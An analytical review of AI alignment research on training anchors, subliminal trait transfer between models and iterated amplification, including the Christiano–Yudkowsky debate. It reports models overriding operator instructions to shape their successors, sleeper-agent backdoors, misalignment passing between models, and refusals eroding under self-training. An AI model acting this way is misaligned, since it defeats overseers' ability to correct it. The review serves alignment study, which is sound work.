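*Emergent Alignment* (Kolář, 2026) used a frozen copy of the original model both to judge whether the learner's answers were ethical and as the reference in DPO training, which steered the learner away from answers the copy had rejected. After fine-tuning on bad code, Qwen3-4B scored 91 out of 100 for alignment with this method and 85 without it. Because the copy did both jobs, the six-point gain can't be attributed to its use as a reference alone.

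Kolář also tried the method on a *sleeper agent*, a model with a hidden fault that appears only after a particular trigger. The method didn't detect the fault while it was dormant, but it detected and corrected the bad behaviour once the trigger had activated it.

### Faults that the training prompts don't reveal

The sleeper agent illustrates a general weakness of anchors. A KL penalty measures closeness only on the prompts used in training, and two models can agree on nearly all of those prompts and still behave very differently elsewhere. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the learner always responds to it with an answer that the original gives one time in 1,000. The divergence on that prompt is 6.9 nats, but it averages only 0.0007 nats over all prompts. If the trigger never appears in training, the measured divergence can be zero.

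The connection between training prompts and other behaviour can also run the opposite way. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher by training on data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could pass between models in the same way.

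#### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Let both start at $\theta_0$, and let the teacher acquire a trait through one small training step $\Delta = -\epsilon \nabla L(\theta_0)$, where $L$ is a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger. Let $J$ describe how small weight changes affect the outputs on some unrelated set of prompts. The teacher's outputs on those prompts differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of training the student to match them, with learning rate $\eta$ and squared error, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. Its loss on the trait then changes by

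$$\nabla L(\theta_0)^\top\, \eta J^\top J \Delta \;=\; -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\| J\Delta \|^2 \;\le\; 0$$

The student therefore moves towards the trait or stays where it is, whatever the prompts are about. This result holds only for small steps, and only when the student and teacher start from the same weights.

When the lag is small, the pull of a KL penalty has the same form, with the Fisher information matrix in place of $J^\top J$. This may help explain why Kaczér and colleagues could protect a model's answers to everyday questions with a penalty that compared only answers about code or law.

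Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the shared start matters. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million weights that differed in starting weights, training data order, or both. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students and counted the runs that beat every control.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
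|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that transfer requires teacher and student to share their starting weights. These results contradict that, although transfer is much stronger between copies of the same model. The signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still picked up 40% to 92% of the preference.

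#### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of *LoRA*, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained every weight. It also depended on the prompt. A student that had learned to prefer wolves named them in 50% of its answers when its instructions matched those in training, and in 13% with no instructions. The untrained model did so in 9%. Tang and colleagues, however, saw the effect in Pythia even when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

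It is also unclear whether these students acquire values. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the usual experiments can't show whether a student gains the teacher's preference or only a tendency to mention what the teacher prefers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students may pick up related traits too, which a test for the teacher's own trait can miss.

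#### Copies pass on faults and virtues

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to on-policy self-distillation in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They started a teacher and a student from the same safe model and misaligned only the teacher. The student then wrote its own answers to harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token in them. The student still became misaligned, more so than when it trained on answers written by the teacher. An aligned teacher could also reverse misalignment in a student.

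A lagged copy shares the learner's starting weights, so this kind of transfer should be easy. A frozen original can pull the learner back towards the original's good behaviour, and also towards any fault the model had before training. A moving anchor can pick up a new fault from the learner and reinforce it, even on prompts unrelated to the fault. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as the content of the data. Filtering harmful text out of a self-teacher's training prompts would therefore not be enough.

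### Missing comparisons

Of these experiments, only the multilingual study compares frozen and moving anchors on safety, and it tests only one model. Kaczér et al. and Kolář compare training with a frozen original as the anchor to training without an anchor. The studies of subliminal learning vary the teacher's traits, the starting weights or the training method, but not how often a self-teacher is updated.

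None of these papers tests whether an anchor keeps a model honest when lying would earn more reward, willing to accept correction, or equally well behaved when it believes nobody is watching. *RL's Razor* includes TruthfulQA, but that test checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which depends partly on what it knows. A more direct experiment would start with a model that has one known virtue and one known hidden fault. Researchers could train copies of it on an unrelated task with a frozen anchor, a moving anchor or no anchor, stop each run at the same level of new skill, and then measure how much of the virtue and the fault remained.

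## Iterated amplification and the argument that values survive copying

In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with help from copies of an earlier model, and each new model is trained to give the same answers without help. Christiano hopes that if the first model is trustworthy, every later one will be too.

Answering with the model's help is *amplification*, and training a model to imitate the result is *distillation*. If $H$ is the person and $A_n$ is the model after round $n$, then

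$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distill}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big)$$

A model that imitates one person gains few abilities the person lacks. Training a model to maximise a reward can take it further, but the model may exploit errors in the reward. Iterated amplification is meant to produce models that exceed human ability without relying on such a reward.

### One question, two rounds

Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system.

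In the first round, the person wants to know which design would cost less to build. The starting model can't answer that, but it can identify finished projects similar to each design and list their costs. The person adjusts those costs for the differences to reach an answer. After training on many such answers, the new model can compare the costs of two designs directly.

In round two, the person asks which design is better overall. The new model answers questions about cost, usefulness and risk, which it learned to do in round one, and the person weighs the answers. The person's values enter the training data at this step, because facts alone can't settle which risks the city should accept or whose journeys matter most. The next model is then trained to make the overall comparison by itself.

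If the person consults the model twice per question, and the first model contributes nothing, the model imitates one person after round one, three people after round two, seven after round three, and 1,023 after round ten. *Capability amplification* unrolls the rounds in this way to show that each one reduces to a computation built only from the person's own judgements and tools. The full computation would grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Distillation avoids this growth because each new model answers without consulting anyone.

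### Which copy the person consults

Descriptions of the scheme differ on whether the model the person consults stays fixed during training. In the round-by-round version, a form of periodic refresh, the person consults the finished model from the previous round, which stays fixed while its successor trains. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) instead describes repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that same model, so the target changes as the model learns. In this version, the person also inspects the model, with its help, whenever the target changes.

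The main text of the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues refers to copies of the current agent, but the copy is actually an EMA anchor with an update rate of roughly 0.001. According to an appendix, averaging seemed to make training more stable in early experiments without slowing it much. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so it is weak evidence that the lag matters.

In every version, the learner's target comes from the person and a recent copy of the learner, and only the person is supposed to stay the same. Training starts from the original model, but no term in the loss keeps the learner close to it. If the person always consulted the original, progress would stop after one round, because the learner could never do better than one person helped by the weakest model.

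### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five puzzles with known answers. One is like a game in which 64 people sit in numbered seats and a fixed rule determines where the occupant of each seat moves next. The task is to find where a given person will be after a given number of moves, up to 63.

A hand-written algorithm took the person's role. It could look up a single move, so it could work out two or three moves without help. Once the learner had copied those answers, the algorithm could combine two of the learner's two-move answers to get four moves, or two three-move answers and one lookup to get seven. The next stages covered 8 to 15 moves, then 16 to 31, then 32 to 63. The stages overlapped because training ran continuously.

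The other puzzles were evaluating chains of definitions, adding up the values that match a pattern, finding the shortest route through a network, and finding the label of a connected group. The learner solved all five, at worst somewhat more slowly than a network trained directly on the correct answers. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question, but it called the hand-written algorithm only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while direct training required tens of millions of correct answers.

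There were so few calls because a second network learned to imitate the algorithm and produced most of the training answers. If developers did the same with a real person, the supposedly fixed part of the anchor would be a learned copy that keeps changing.

These results show that a learner can train toward a target built from an averaged copy of itself, without an outside reward and without training collapsing. But errors built up. The learner was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate on each harder set of questions than the learner was on the previous set, because the team needed several correct answers from the learner at once.

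### The argument by induction

The case that values survive has the form of a mathematical induction:

1. The first model is acceptable.
2. If a model is acceptable, so is a person working with copies of it.
3. If that team is acceptable, so is a model trained to imitate it.

If all three hold, every model in the sequence is acceptable, however many rounds there are. An acceptable model can still make mistakes. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses the word *corrigible* for a model that is honest, volunteers useful information and follows instructions, and such a model can still misjudge, for example, the cost of a tunnel.

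The first step can be almost trivial. *Capability amplification* starts from a model that never outputs anything and so can't do harm. A developer today would more likely start from a pretrained language model, which could already have hidden faults.

The second step requires that harmless answers don't combine into a harmful plan. Christiano gives an example in which they might. A person asks one copy what the user wants and asks another which behaviour would best satisfy those wants. Both questions are harmless, but together they create a system that pursues a possibly mistaken description of the user's wishes as far as it can.

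The third step requires that training adds no new aims. The imitator trains on only a sample of questions, so it could match the team on those and behave differently on others. Christiano and colleagues also expect that in many applications the model would be trained to maximise a reward learned from the team's answers. The model could then exploit errors in the reward, which is the problem that imitation was meant to avoid.

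### When copying errors accumulate

Suppose each round preserves a given value with 99% probability, losses are independent across rounds, and a lost value is never restored. The chance that the value survives 50 rounds is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. An inductive argument that allows a small chance of loss at each step therefore can't guarantee that the value survives many steps.

The outcome is very different if later rounds can restore values lost in earlier ones. The table keeps the 1% loss per round and varies the chance that a round restores a missing value.

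| Chance of repair per round | Value present after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| 10% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Amplification can also give worse results than the first row. If every answer depends on two answers from the previous model, and one bad answer spoils the result, the chance of a good answer falls to about 53% after six rounds.

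Correcting a learner's mistakes requires something that doesn't make the same mistakes. In the shortest-route puzzle, the algorithm gets the next point on the route from the learner and looks up whether a link to that point exists. If it doesn't, the algorithm picks another point. The lookup is always right, so some of the learner's mistakes never reach the training data. No such lookup exists for whether an answer reflects good values. The person could check this instead, but only for faults they can recognise.

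#### Voting among copies

Christiano proposes reducing occasional failures through *reliability amplification*, which combines several mostly trustworthy copies into a more trustworthy group. In the simplest case, three copies answer and the majority wins. If each copy fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the majority fails about 0.03% of the time. An answer that depends on ten such votes all being right then fails about 0.3% of the time, compared with nearly 10% for one that depends on ten single copies.

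With these numbers, an error rate $\epsilon$ becomes roughly $30\epsilon^2$ after one round of voting and combining. The error rate shrinks with each round if it starts below about 3.3% and grows if it starts above that. So voting can make an unreliable induction reliable, but only if the copies are already fairly reliable.

Open-ended questions are harder, because good copies may each propose a different good plan. The copies then have to recognise which proposals are sound. If they can't, a majority may never form, and choosing at random doesn't reduce the error rate. If the good copies are split between two proposals that seem good, one bad copy could also cast the deciding vote for the one with a flaw the others have missed.

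A bigger problem is that copies of one model are not independent. They have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Christiano points out that an argument clever enough to turn one copy against its task would also turn ten copies, so having them vote would not help.

For this Christiano proposes *security amplification*, which breaks every question into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. He would feel fairly safe assuming that none of 100 million simple questions contains an attack, but unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$. Breaking questions up also makes the system less capable. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly, and after enough rounds the system might only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano hopes that a system limited in this way could still reason its way to what it needs, but he treats this as an open question.

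### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, explained his doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Christiano agrees that most of the difficulties are real but is more hopeful about solving them.

#### Good parts and a bad whole

Yudkowsky disputes the second step of the induction. A crowd of kind people could run a computer program by hand, each following simple rules, and the program could still do something terrible. Their kindness wouldn't affect the program, because none of them would understand what it was doing. Similarly, if a team of copies can understand things that no single copy does, the copies' good intentions may not affect how the team uses that understanding.

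He asks how workers who each live for one day, long enough to learn algebra but not calculus, could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If they managed it only by following rules they didn't understand, they couldn't tell whether the method was being put to good use.

Christiano replies that particular optimisation pressures make systems harmful, and that he aims to combine weak agents in ways that add ability without adding those pressures. He agrees that well-meaning agents can build a harmful optimiser, and says amplification works only if they can improve without doing so. He had already raised a similar problem in *Capability amplification*, where he asks how people who each have one day and know no calculus could write a good textbook on general relativity, and concedes that this sounds hard.

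Christiano hopes that experiments on simple tasks can settle this disagreement. If people can divide advanced work into pieces that each worker understands, Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker. The 2018 puzzles don't help show whether people can do this, because they were chosen from problems that people already knew how to divide.

#### No outside score

The scheme resembles AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go by using its network to search through possible moves, training the network to predict the result of the search, and repeating the cycle. But AlphaGo Zero also had an outside score, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Yudkowsky describes a different Go network, whose moves improve a little when it runs for longer. If the original network would eventually stop improving, then training a second network to produce the improved moves directly, and running that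 one for longer still, won't make the play improve indefinitely. Without an outside score, the process can only approach the result the original would reach if it ran forever.

Christiano accepts this but doesn't consider it a strong objection. He expects that people, even if each has little time, would eventually converge on good enough answers. His confidence therefore depends on a view about human reasoning rather than on the training method.

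#### Imitations of imitations

The most damaging objection is probably to the third step of the induction. Yudkowsky grants that a perfect imitation of a good person would be as good as the person, but he asks how quickly that guarantee fails as the imitation gets worse. This matters because each round trains an imitation of a team that already contains imitations.

His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A test can easily confirm that it solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending signals by manipulating the computer's memory. An imitator that human judges can't tell from a person could have similar hidden faults. The kind of imperfection in a copy therefore matters more than the amount. A slightly less intelligent copy of a good person might be safe, but a copy with small faults chosen to escape notice might not be.

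Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible and says his approach doesn't depend on it. He wants a smarter overseer, built by amplification, to examine the weaker model's internal reasoning for hidden aims. He also wants methods that search for situations where the model would behave badly. He considers both problems hard, and says that a proof that either is impossible to solve would largely convince him the approach is doomed. The inductive argument therefore depends on a way of correcting copying errors that didn't exist when he wrote.

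#### A dangerous starting point

Copying a person faithfully may take more ability than outperforming one. For example, a Go program that plays exactly like a past master is harder to build than one that beats him. Yudkowsky concludes that a learner able to imitate people well enough for iterated amplification would already be dangerous, and that developers would first have to make it safe by some other means.

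Christiano answers that the copies can be poor, as long as their mistakes make them less capable and not malicious. We again need experiments to find out whether training produces mistakes of that kind.

### Values measured over several generations

Later studies have trained models on their own or their predecessors' outputs and tracked a trait over time. None tests iterated amplification, but they do test whether copying a model preserves its behaviour.

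#### Traits that fade or hold steady

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. Each model then wrote training data for the next. In most experiments every generation started from the same initial weights, so only the data carried the trait forward.

The traits usually faded or stayed about the same. With enough data, one trait lasted for 20 generations without growing. A trait counted as amplified if, in the fourth generation or later, its score out of 100 was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's. This happened in only 12 of 270 trials with document-style data. Amplification was also sensitive to small changes in the amount of data. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples, but nearly vanished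 when it trained on 26.

Amplification became common when each generation continued from the last one's weights and trained with DPO. The preferred replies came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. The reference was reset to the current model at the start of each cycle, and with such resets changes can add up without limit. Starting each generation from the initial weights mostly prevented amplification, much as restarting from the original policy was the most robust option in repeated RLHF. But the DPO data always rewarded differing from the initial model, so the amplification wasn't just a side effect of copying.

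Roe and colleagues find this reassuring because harmful traits seldom grew, but the induction also requires good traits to last. Restarts may help preserve a value already in the initial weights, since every generation begins with it, but a value that the person added in a later round could fade just as the planted traits did.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a trait through ten generations in three lineages. The training data had been filtered to remove the trait's content, so any transfer was subliminal. The first models expressed the trait in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% by the tenth generation. If every step had lost the same proportion as the first, less than 1% would have remained. Later losses averaged about 10% per generation, so the loss in one step can be a poor predictor of the loss over many.

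The trait could also be present without showing in the models' answers, so a test of the answers alone could miss it. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the tenth-generation models never expressed the trait on the keyword test, but a probe of their internal activity still detected it on every prompt.

#### Safety that wears away

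*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested was less safe after training itself on tasks it had generated. When the researchers ran one self-training method for 200 steps on two 7-billion-weight models and measured safety every ten steps, safety declined gradually. An agent trained to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites. These before-and-after comparisons don't show how much of the damage came from self-training in particular, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

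The experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closer to a failure of the induction itself. Training with harmless phrases made an initially safe model refuse fewer harmful requests when the self-teacher always had the newest weights. In an appendix, the same training with the self-teacher frozen at the original model did not increase compliance with harmful requests. This comparison covers only one phrase and only the version in which the self-teacher writes the answers, but it shows that updating the self-teacher caused the loss of refusals.

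Another version replaced the fixed phrase with a simulated user, a frozen language model instructed to be positive and to accept refusals. It began by praising the learner for refusing, but compliance on one set of harmful requests still rose from 31% to as much as 55% when the learner wrote the answers. The simulated user praised whatever it received, so it kept praising the learner after the answers became unsafe. A fixed overseer is therefore not enough to stop drift, because it also has to object when something goes wrong.

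The effect grew with model size in the Qwen3 family. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, became slightly less compliant, while compliance in the 32-billion-weight model rose by 64 points. Only one family was tested at several sizes, but the trend is a concern for a scheme whose later models are supposed to be much more capable than its first.

#### Models that influence their successors

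The induction treats the previous copy as an assistant that answers questions, but a capable model might also help choose its successor's training data. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models this kind of influence and examined how they used it. A model whose idea of itself allowed a successor to count as the same self made the successor its continuation about half the time, against the operator's instructions. Most of the time, it also passed on its own view of what it was.

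Such a model acts to keep its successor like itself, which might preserve its values but would also preserve its faults. It did so by overriding the person, who is the part of the anchor meant to correct those faults.

### What nobody has tested

Christiano and colleagues say their puzzles provide no evidence about whether people can break down interesting real-world problems. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and said later versions would probably use feedback from real people. The puzzles also didn't involve values, because every answer was either right or wrong.

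The later studies measure traits and safety over many generations, but they leave out amplification. In these studies, no person divides questions among a team of copies to get answers that a single copy couldn't produce. The studies can show that copying sometimes loses a value or weakens a safeguard, but not whether a careful person who consulted copies at every round would notice and repair the loss. None of these experiments follows a value through even two rounds of the full scheme.
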